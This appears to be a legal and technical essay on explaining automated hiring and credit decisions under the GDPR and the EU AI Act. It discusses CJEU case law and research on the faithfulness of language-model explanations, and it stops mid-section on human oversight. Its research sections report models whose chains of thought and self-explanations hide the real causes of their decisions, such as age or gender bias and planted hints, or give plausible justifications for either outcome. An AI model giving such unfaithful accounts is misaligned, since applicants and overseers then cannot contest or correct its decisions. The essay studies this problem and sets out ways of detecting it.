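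A hiring model is different because its output can directly harm the applicant. Whether it is worth excluding models nobody can explain depends partly on how much accuracy the employer would lose, which is likely to vary with the data. A lender's records consist largely of figures such as income, debts and missed payments, which a points table or a short decision tree can use directly. CVs are free text, so somebody has to turn them into categories first, and useful details may be lost. Evidence that a simple model works well for credit would therefore not show that one works well for hiring.

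Accuracy is as hard to measure in lending as in hiring, because a bank does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. A vendor that claims its opaque model is more accurate should have to show what it measured.

The size of the loss in accuracy matters. Suppose the opaque model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 applications and an interpretable one makes 80, including 40 wrongful rejections. If applicants can contest only the interpretable model's rejections, 30 of those 40 people would have to succeed to bring its total down to 50, which seems unlikely. But if the interpretable model made 54 mistakes, including 27 wrongful rejections, only four of those 27 people would have to succeed.

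Supporters of exclusion can reply that being unable to contest a decision is a separate harm, which a count of mistakes leaves out. Dirutigliano and Baldini trace this inability to opacity. A person who knows that an employer misread her work history can correct it and apply again. If she does not know, and twenty employers use the same model, all twenty may reject her for the same reason. Even if a rejection is correct, she cannot check whether it was lawful.

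This reply is strong when the alternative is an interpretable model, but weaker when the alternative is an unaided recruiter. In the earlier example, the recruiter alone made 200 mistakes in 1,000 applications, and the model made 50. If the employer went back to relying on her judgement, mistakes would affect more applicants, and none of them could use Article 86, because it covers only decisions based on a high-risk AI system.

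An employer might keep the language model and still use a process it can explain. The model could extract facts from each CV, such as how many months an applicant had worked with customs declarations, and a fixed points table could turn those facts into a recommendation. The employer would lose whatever the model can infer from details that do not fit the table. But if the model recorded fourteen months instead of forty, the mistake would appear in the letter to the applicant, who could correct it.

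## What courts have required of an explanation

Article 86 has no case law yet. The closest guidance comes from two GDPR cases that the Court of Justice of the European Union has decided since 2023, both about credit agencies that would not fully explain a score. National courts must follow that Court's interpretations of EU law. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. It argues that these cases can help to interpret Article 86, which leaves many legal questions unanswered, as the GDPR did.

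Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. A rejected applicant therefore has to know whether the GDPR already entitles her to the same explanation.

| Right | When it applies | What the organisation must explain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
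| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases a decision with such effects on the output of an Annex III system, and the person considers the impact adverse | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

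The newest right to an explanation is in the Consumer Credit Directive. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), it applies from 20 November 2026 and covers any decision in which automated processing was "involved". A refused borrower therefore doesn't have to argue about whether a bank employee or a computer made the decision. She can also ask for human intervention, give her point of view and request a review. Job applicants have no equivalent right, so their protection under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions still depends on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

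### When the recruiter decides and when she only confirms

If the recruiter spends five minutes on each application, overrides the model when she disagrees and writes down her reasons, her decisions are not solely automated, so the GDPR right to an explanation probably does not apply. The phrase "at least in those cases" in Article 15(1)(h) leaves some room to argue that the right extends further, but both of the Court's rulings concern solely automated decisions. The applicant would have to rely on Article 86, and the employer could use the recruiter's notes to answer the applicant's request.

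Now suppose the recruiter approves 200 recommendations at once without opening any of the files. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". The decisions are therefore still solely automated, despite her click. The applicant has the GDPR right, and Article 86 can add only what the GDPR does not provide. The bigger problem for the employer is that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

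This gives the employer a strong reason to argue that its recruiter really decides. But while the start date of Article 86 remains unsettled, that argument could leave the applicant with neither right. The GDPR right would not apply because a human decided, and the AI Act right might not apply until December 2027. To rely on the GDPR, she would have to show that the recruiter's review was a formality, and the employer holds the logs that could prove it.

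### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

Many recruiters fall between these two cases because they open the files but almost always follow the recommendation. The first ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), is relevant to them. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to do more, and OQ challenged the refusal in Wiesbaden's administrative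 court.

The Wiesbaden court asked whether calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with somebody. The Court of Justice held that it is, interpreting "decision" broadly to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and the score affected OQ significantly, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

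The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not explain it because a bank generally does not have the information to do so. An employer that buys recommendations from a vendor is in much the same position as the bank.

German courts have started to apply the ruling. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the Bayreuth regional court presumed that a company that pays for a credit agency's services relies heavily on the score, unless someone proves otherwise. A similar presumption would help job applicants, who cannot see how a recruiter works, but no ruling has yet extended it to hiring software.

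If the recruiter rejects 98 of every 100 applicants whom the model marks down, an applicant could argue that the recommendation was the real decision. The employer could reply that the recruiter agreed with the model because it was right, and that SCHUFA concerned a score that one company calculated and another used, whereas an employer that runs its own model can answer for the whole process. That second argument is weaker if a vendor calculates the score and the employer doesn't know how. The agreement rate alone would not settle the matter, so a court could also look at how long the recruiter spent on each file and whether she had any information the model lacked.

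### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the duty to explain

*SCHUFA* settled when a score counts as a decision, but left open how much the company has to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more, and lost in 2019. It had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score.

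The agency provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged this decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court noticed that the information the agency had given CK showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract because of the agency's assessment.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

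The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court also held that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain.

The Court of Justice of the European Union based this standard on the purpose of the explanation. Article 22(3) of the GDPR allows people to give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the test as whether the explanation enables the person to "understand and challenge" the decision.

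It also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that told CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. A company can give this kind of counterfactual without publishing its formula.

The word "actually" matters most when an explanation is untrue, because a plausible account of some other calculation would not meet the agency's duty. If the agency had not used the "equal weighting" it had described to CK, it had to explain the difference and how it had produced the real assessment.

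But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a separate right to verify the explanation. It only pointed out that another part of Article 15 lets her check whether her personal data are correct. CK might therefore learn that the agency had her date of birth wrong, but still be unable to tell whether its account of the calculation was true.

The ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A judge may therefore be able to compare the explanation with the real calculation even if CK cannot. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. Austria had a rule that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a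 rule.

### What Austria ordered next

The Vienna court does not appear to have published a decision applying the ruling to CK. But Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) had suspended a separate complaint about a credit agency while it waited for the ruling, and it decided that complaint on 28 May 2025.

PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in 2018 the agency sent the complainant a three-page answer and denied that it made automated decisions. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies two scores for the complainant, both indicating very good creditworthiness, although it had earlier claimed to have no specific scoring data. The agency also relied on trade secrecy, but it never specified which information was secret or submitted it for review, despite the court's repeated requests.

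The court rejected the trade secret claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain, in a way that would make the logic understandable, how it had used the complainant's data. The agency also had to state its purposes more specifically, since "providing credit information" was too vague. If it did not comply, it would face enforcement. The complainant had waited almost six and a half years for this order.

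Austria's data protection authority, a regulator rather than a court, gave more detail in a decision on another agency, KSV1870. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, KSV1870 had to explain its statistical principles, how each item of data influenced the result, and what the score could mean for a person's contracts. An average person had to be able to understand the explanation. An employer using a language model could only estimate each item's influence by testing the model.

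### Which parts carry over to Article 86

Metikoš and Ausloos expect the GDPR cases to help with Article 86. *Déjà vu?* (2025) puts more weight on what Article 86 adds, concluding that it complements the GDPR's protection despite the apparent similarities between the two provisions. These positions are compatible, but the first gives a court more reason to copy a GDPR standard into the AI Act.

The rule on complexity should carry over easily to Article 86, which has no exception for complicated systems and requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful". An employer therefore could not comply by sending an applicant technical documents that she can't follow.

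It is less clear whether the explanation has to describe what the model "actually" did. The GDPR right covers the logic of the automated processing, while Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of the employer's decision. On the narrow reading of Article 86, a recruiter only has to give their own reasons for the decision. Demková's example of the travel authorisation seems to support this reading, but Sovrano and colleagues infer that an explanation must accurately represent the model's behaviour.

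The Court relied on the right to contest a decision in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which has no counterpart in Article 86. This gives the narrow reading some support, but recital 171 of the AI Act describes the explanation as a basis for exercising rights, which is close to the same purpose. At the very least, the employer's account of the system's role has to be true. The employer could not tell an applicant that the model had only sorted the files if it had recommended rejecting her.

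Only part of the procedure for trade secrets would carry over to the AI Act. The Court drew on general case law about how judges should handle confidential evidence, which a national court could also apply to a claim under Article 86. But it relied on the GDPR for the data protection authority's role, and the AI Act doesn't clearly give market surveillance authorities the task of deciding how much an individual applicant may see.

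Article 86 is wider than the GDPR in two respects. It covers decisions in which a human took a real part, and the explanation it requires is not limited to how an organisation used personal data. If the model compared an applicant's CV with a list of requirements that the vendor wrote, the list might be a main element of the decision even though it contains no information about her.

### The two Bulgarian cases on Article 86

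The Sofia District Court has tried to get the Court of Justice to interpret Article 86 itself. In the first case, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer said the company's automatic calculation of fees was automated decision-making subject to Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington.

*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists the Sofia court's 17 questions. The court asked whether a consumer is entitled to know which algorithm and parameters produced an invoice. It also asked whether a court can demand the source code and the "black box data", and whether a judge must be able to review the automated decision. It further asked whether a customer should have to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its algorithm only after suing him.

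The case probably falls outside Article 86. Annex III does not list phone billing, and software that multiplies minutes by a tariff may not be an AI system. On any reading of the Act, the dispute also began before Article 86 applied. The Court can refuse to answer a question that is hypothetical or unrelated to the facts of the case.

The status of this first reference is unclear. In July 2025, the Sofia court made a second reference in a case between the same parties. The Court dismissed it that December as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). That order did not interpret Article 86. In May 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still described the first reference as a case for the judges to decide.

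The other Bulgarian case, C-245/25, is closer to the recruiter's situation. It is a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins, and the evidence includes an expert's report. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the software's makers did not intend it for the EU market. The expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge.

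The eighth of the Sofia court's ten questions is whether such a check satisfies the right to an explanation under Article 86. Answering yes would be a poor reading of the article, because an employer might then be able to answer a rejected applicant by telling her that an experienced recruiter had checked the recommendation. The check may show that the result is reasonable, but the applicant still would not know why she was rejected. If the recruiter found her own grounds while checking, the employer could explain those, but the check itself would still not be the explanation.

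The seventh question is whether the expert must fully explain the algorithm behind every calculation. According to EU Law Radar, requiring this would prevent courts from using proprietary software, but not requiring it could let a software licence determine how much anyone can explain. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling offers a compromise, because the GDPR does not require the whole algorithm and a judge can examine information that the company wants to keep secret.

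This reference may also fail on scope. Point 8 of Annex III covers systems intended for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority to help it research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar thinks a literal reading excludes the expert's software, since the expert is not a judicial authority and the software was for actuarial arithmetic. But if the software reconstructs accidents, as MLex reports, it comes closer to interpreting facts, and a court-appointed expert arguably works on the court's behalf. Even then, the maker must have intended the software for that use. The parties are also companies, and Article 86 probably does not protect an insurer in the way it protects a job applicant.

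The Sofia court recognised the timing problem and asked whether a national court may seek an interpretation of rules that do not apply yet, and whether the Act covers older disputes whose effects continue after it starts to apply. Smith concluded in May that neither Bulgarian case could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet", and that both had structural problems besides timing. EU Law Radar lists C-245/25 as pending, and there appears to have been no judgment by early December.

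### Whether any ruling covers the model's reasoning

No ruling so far requires an account of how a model reasoned. Under the GDPR, the Court of Justice requires a true and understandable account of which personal data a company used and how it used them to reach the result. For a points-based credit score, that is almost the same as an account of the reasoning, because the formula is all the reasoning there is. Dun & Bradstreet could have looked up what its formula did with CK's data, and the dispute was about how much it had to tell her. The Court has not yet decided a case where the company cannot look up the reasons, as when an employer uses a language model that marks down a job application.

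Some of the Court's wording favours the applicant. It wrote that people must be able to understand "the reasons which led to that decision", and it cited guidelines under which a company should tell them the rationale or the criteria it relied on. But it also described the test as whether a person can understand which of her data the company used. An employer could meet that test without knowing anything about the model's reasoning.

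Suppose the recruiter only confirms the model's recommendations, so the GDPR applies. In a letter, the employer tells an applicant that the model received her CV and the job description. The employer adds that the model was told to score experience, qualifications and language skills out of 100 and to recommend against anyone below 60, and that she scored 52. The letter is short and clear, and it describes a procedure, but only the one the employer told the model to follow. If the model also marked her down for a career break, the letter does not give the principles the system actually applied, which is the same fault as Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting".

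The employer could rerun her application several times without the career break and, if the recommendation changed each time, tell her so. The Court has already accepted that this kind of explanation may be enough. It would show that the break made a difference, but not how the model reasoned.

The Court based the duty to explain on what people need in order to contest a decision, and they need it just as much when the company does not understand its own system. An employer therefore has a weak argument if it claims that the Court rejected only complexity as an excuse, and that it is still excused because explaining a language model is impossible. But the Court has not decided what a company must do if it has tested its system and still cannot give a true explanation.

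## Whether a language model's explanations show why it decided

The Court of Justice requires a company to explain the procedure it "actually" applied, so an employer that uses a language model needs to know why the model recommended rejecting an applicant. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what caused the output. Reading an explanation is not enough to tell whether it is faithful.

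An employer can look for an explanation in three ways. It can read the model's chain of thought, though most employers can see a summary at best. It can ask the model afterwards why it recommended rejection, and researchers call the answer a self-explanation. Or it can use a separate explanation method, which is software that estimates which parts of the CV affected the recommendation.

A chain of thought can influence the answer because it comes first, but a self-explanation is written after the answer and cannot have influenced it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates its self-explanation by the same process that produced the answer, without access to information about that process.

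### Testing an explanation by changing the CV

Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies for an office job, and her CV gives her date of birth. The employer runs the CV through the model 50 times, and the model recommends against her in 40 runs. The employer then changes only the date of birth, making her 38, and repeats the test. This time the model recommends against her in 15 runs. Her age therefore raised the rejection rate from 30% to 80%. If the model's explanations never mention age, they are unfaithful, even if the reasons they give are good.

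*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults in explanations. An explanation is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, such as the applicant's age, and unsound if it cites something that had no influence. For example, the explanation is unsound if the model keeps citing her weak French, but describing her as fluent doesn't change its answer.

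Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn this kind of test into a score. For each detail in the input, they measure how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the explanations cite it. The score is the correlation between the two. Luo and colleagues use the same score with a simpler measure of the shift, which for a yes-or-no recommendation is just the difference between the two rates. For the applicant, the results might be:

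| Detail changed in the CV | Change in rejection rate | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 50 points | 0% |
| Relevant experience | 20 points | 90% |
| Languages | 5 points | 60% |

The correlation between how much a detail matters and how often the explanations cite it is about −0.79, so they tend to cite a detail less often the more it matters.

The employer has to choose its edits carefully. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanation methods, includes artificial CV statements in which gender affects an applicant's rating only through factors such as education and work experience. A test that changed only the stated gender could miss that influence. The same applies to age, which a graduation date or a first job in 1990 also reveals.

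Many experiments use a simpler test, in which researchers add a hint to a question. *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions the model answers correctly, adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. In hiring, the equivalent of the hint might be a manager's note on an applicant's file, such as "not keen on this one".

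### What the tests have found

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age in 62% of the first set of trials and 72% of the second, but never cited gender. A rejected man who received one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect sex discrimination.

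That example does not show how common the problem is. In their main experiment, Matton and colleagues used 30 questions that invite stereotyping and collected 50 answers to each version of a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions. The plausible range for GPT-4o's score of 0.56, for example, is 0.24 to 0.86.

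The score also does not show what an explanation hides. GPT-3.5 scored best on the stereotyping questions, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's more often hid what looked like the effect of safety training. For example, when asked which of two men was incompetent, both GPT models almost always declined to choose and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But they often picked one of the men when the researchers removed the information about who was rich.

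These models predate reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on both kinds. In a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans, using different hints, got 59% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training a model to reason therefore seems to make it acknowledge hints more often, but the rates depend heavily on the test.

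Luo and colleagues ran the hint test on two small models from 2026. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B named it as a reason in 22.5% of cases and Gemma 4 12B in 12%. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and might do better or worse. When the researchers told the two models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed, overall faithfulness scores improved. But in the cases where the hint still changed the answer, Qwen named it only 1.9% of the time and Gemma never did. If an employer tells its model to disregard age, age might likewise affect fewer decisions but go unmentioned when it does.

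Two studies tested models' explanations of hiring decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) had a model decide from a résumé and a job description whether to interview somebody, and found hidden biases, meaning details that changed the decision without appearing in the chain of thought. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, tested what happens when a staff member asks the model to change its decision. In one example, the model switched from rejecting the applicant to shortlisting her, and its finding on whether her résumé met the required qualifications changed from "not met" to "met", although the résumé was the same. In other cases, a request changed the decision but not the stated findings, so the two contradicted each other.

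### When the chain of thought does real work

Barez and colleagues mention other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They also discuss the view that a chain of thought is more trustworthy on hard tasks. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out the steps, in which case the steps help cause the answer.

A model probably needs little written reasoning for much of CV screening, such as noticing that an applicant for a nursing job has no licence or forming an overall impression of a CV. It may settle on a recommendation early and then keep writing, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) calls "performative" reasoning. A vendor with enough access could check for this using the tests described in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which make the model answer early or remove steps from its reasoning. If the recommendation stays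 the same after the vendor cuts off the reasoning, the model did not need the missing part.

Even when a model relies on its written reasoning to reach a decision, that reasoning may omit a cause. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: its steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the chain must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The third condition matters most to the 58-year-old applicant. A model might compare her experience with the job description, step by step, and still judge the same gap more harshly because of her age. Its chain of thought would then describe the comparison but omit the influence of her age, which she could sue over.

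### Explanations of unequal quality

Applicants may also get better or worse explanations depending on who they are. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgment. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a demographic detail, usually signalled by a name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it.

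Across 400 pairs, the two explanations differed in length by 30 words on average, with a median of 13.5. The average gap was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures ignore which group got the longer text, so arbitrary variation in wording would also produce a gap. Consistent differences between groups are more informative, and most are small. Women got explanations about 17 words longer than men's. Muslims got about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians, but this is based on only 40 pairs. Older people's explanations were 2.6 words shorter than younger people's, a difference that is not statistically significant. The study therefore gives little evidence that older applicants get worse explanations, and only two of its 20 hiring scenarios varied age.

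In Veldanda's experiment, the models were explaining decisions they had not made. Veldanda then asked each model to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario and, apart from four technical failures, got an explanation every time. An employer that asks its model to explain a rejection will probably get plausible reasons, but it could have got equally plausible reasons for inviting the same candidate.

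### Whether usefulness is a better standard

Herrewijnen and colleagues think the usual faithfulness tests do not suit a language model's explanations of its own answers. The tests rely on the model behaving consistently, but it can give different answers to the same input, and removing a comma can change its answer. The tests also rely on a detail losing its influence when it is removed from the input, but the model may fill the gap from general knowledge or react to how unnatural the edited text looks.

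The first two problems are manageable. An employer can run each version 50 times, as Matton and colleagues did, and can also test changes that should not affect the decision. If changing the applicant's hobby from chess to cycling moves the rejection rate by two points and changing her age moves it by 50 points, sensitivity to wording is a poor explanation for the difference. The third problem is harder, especially when the change is large, such as deleting half of the applicant's career from her CV.

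Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge self-explanations by whether people can use them to make better decisions and take action. For example, a model could present arguments for and against an applicant and leave the recruiter to assess them. This fits the narrow reading of Article 86, under which the recruiter gives her own reasons and what caused the model's output matters less. But Herrewijnen and colleagues say usefulness should complement faithfulness, not replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. If the letter says the 58-year-old's French was too weak when the real reason was her age, she might spend €900 on a course, apply again and be rejected for the same reason.

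### What feature attribution can tell an applicant

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known method, SHAP, divides the difference between an applicant's score and the model's average score among the details of her application. If the average is 61 and she scored 52, SHAP might assign −6 to her experience, −5 to her career break and +2 to her languages, which add up to the difference of −9. SHAP calculates a detail's share by adding it to different sets of the other details and averaging the change in the score. Ten details have 1,024 combinations, so exact calculation is feasible. A 300-word CV treated word by word has 2^300, so the software has to estimate. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) produces importance scores for the words in résumés that GPT-4.1 nano had sorted by occupation, but an applicant may not know how to use a score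 for a single word such as "managed".

Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods against the AI Act. For Article 86, they require an explanation to include every detail that influenced the output, to include no others, to stay stable when the input barely changes, and to be short. Resistance to manipulation counts for half as much as each of these. They rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. SHAP came first with 0.80. Anchors, which finds short if-then rules, came second with 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build rules, got 0.67.

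These scores are expert judgements, not measurements. Sovrano and colleagues got first estimates from ChatGPT and changed all of them after reviewing the literature. They warn that the scores only rank the methods and do not prove compliance. They did not test the methods on a language model. SHAP's full score for faithfulness applies to exact values. Sovrano and colleagues note that estimated values can be less faithful, which matters for long texts.

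*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* is more cautious about SHAP. In one medical example, the SHAP values for age rise as patients get older, so a doctor might conclude that the model predicts a higher risk for older patients. But for one patient, the predicted risk falls when only her age increases, because age also affects how the model uses her other details. SHAP values mean what most people expect only if each detail contributes separately to the prediction. This condition would not hold in hiring if, for example, the model penalised a career break only in applicants over 50.

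The paper gives the example of a bank that tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she needs $14,000 to get a loan. She plans to save for two years. Her plan works only if the advice still holds when she is 34 and having more than $14,000 does not count against her, and the bank has promised neither. The explanation card would list which changes in her circumstances would leave the advice valid and which might not. The paper proves that people learn nothing reliable about the model from a counterfactual like the bank's advice unless it also holds for small changes in the applicant's details or for similar applicants.

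A bank can supply such a card for a model that uses a table of numbers, because it can check what happens across a range of ages and balances. The paper's cards are for this kind of data. A CV has no comparable ranges, since the same two years of experience can appear in countless wordings. A vendor could test a sample of them, but that would not guarantee that the advice holds for an untested wording.

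### What research on models' internals can explain

Researchers also try to work out what happens inside the network. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, call this mechanistic interpretability and distinguish it from methods that explain a single output. It has had some successes. Barez and colleagues describe one in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it instead described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

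Researchers can also detect some influences that a chain of thought leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In predicting whether the model would use a planted hint, the probes did about as well as another model that read the whole chain of thought. But someone first has to decide what the probe should detect.

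In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that describe a model's activations help to explain ordinary behaviour when nobody knows the cause in advance. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, Opus could also use one of three such tools. None of them improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools usually picked up the relevant detail and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly identified the detail as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

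This negative result applies to only three tools. Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools had helped find unusual behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. But an employer wants to know which detail of an ordinary CV produced an ordinary rejection, which is much closer to the question Karvonen and colleagues asked. An employer that rents its model also cannot read the activations, and Barez and colleagues note that the most detailed methods scale poorly.

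Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models have special insight into themselves. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training. Earlier studies of this question disagree. If the result holds for larger models, an employer has no reason to trust a model's account of its own behaviour more than another model's account of it.

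### An account the employer could send

The most promising method for explaining a single decision is to edit the prompt and see how the model's responses change, which doesn't require looking inside the model or trusting what it writes. Karvonen and colleagues built an AI agent that investigates a surprising behaviour this way, running 5 to 15 experiments and collecting 30 responses to each edited prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed two of the code's parameters. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with an expensive model as the investigator and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. If 20 rejected applicants a month asked for an explanation, an employer might pay at most $40 a month, plus staff time.

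The employer could then write to the 58-year-old: "We ran your application 30 times as you submitted it, and the system recommended against you 27 times. When we changed only your date of birth, to a later one, it did so six times." She could understand this and use it in a discrimination claim. The statement would be true whatever reasons the model gave, provided the employer tested the version that assessed her application, with the same instructions.

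The employer should report the results but interpret them cautiously. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as reliable, because the investigating agent's written explanations are often compelling but partly wrong or incomplete. The results also describe how the model usually responds to her application, not what happened in the run that led to her rejection. That difference hardly matters if the model recommends against her in 27 of 30 runs, but if it does so in only 16, chance is part of the true explanation.

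The employer can check specifically for discrimination. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that replaces the details that hint at protected characteristics with a common baseline and scores the application again. The audit reports how many points those details took off the applicant's score and which ones were responsible. That would address the 58-year-old's main suspicion, but it would not tell her which of her qualifications fell short.

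An employer could also change how it makes the decision, so that the model's explanation is more likely to be true. Luo and colleagues have a second model delete every detail that the first model's explanation did not cite. The first model then answers again from the shortened text in a new conversation. If its explanation cited only an applicant's experience and languages, it would no longer see her date of birth. On the hint questions, this raised the faithfulness score from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The method works only if the second model finds everything it should delete. For example, a graduation date left in the CV would still reveal the applicant's age. The employer also has to do this before it decides, because a recommendation made from a shortened CV in March does not show why the applicant was rejected in January.

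Experiments run after the decision are therefore the better source for a letter explaining a rejection, but they cover only what the employer thought to test. If the model marked the applicant down because her address is in a poor district and nobody tested a different address, the letter will not mention it. The employer can make the letter more useful by listing every change it tested, including those that made no difference, so that she can see what is missing and ask for another test.

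## Whether human overseers catch the errors of a system better than they are

An employer usually experiments with a CV only after rejecting the applicant. Before that, the recruiter may be the only person who can stop a mistake. In the earlier example, the recruiter quadrupled the number of mistakes by overriding a more accurate model whenever she disagreed with it. Whether her review helps depends on how often she overrides the model when it is wrong and how often she overrides it when it is right.

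### When overriding reduces errors

If a decision is a simple yes or no, reversing a wrong recommendation makes it right and reversing a right one makes it wrong. Let p be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that the recruiter overrides, and f the share of right ones that she overrides. Her review reduces the number of errors only if:

d·p > f·(1−p)

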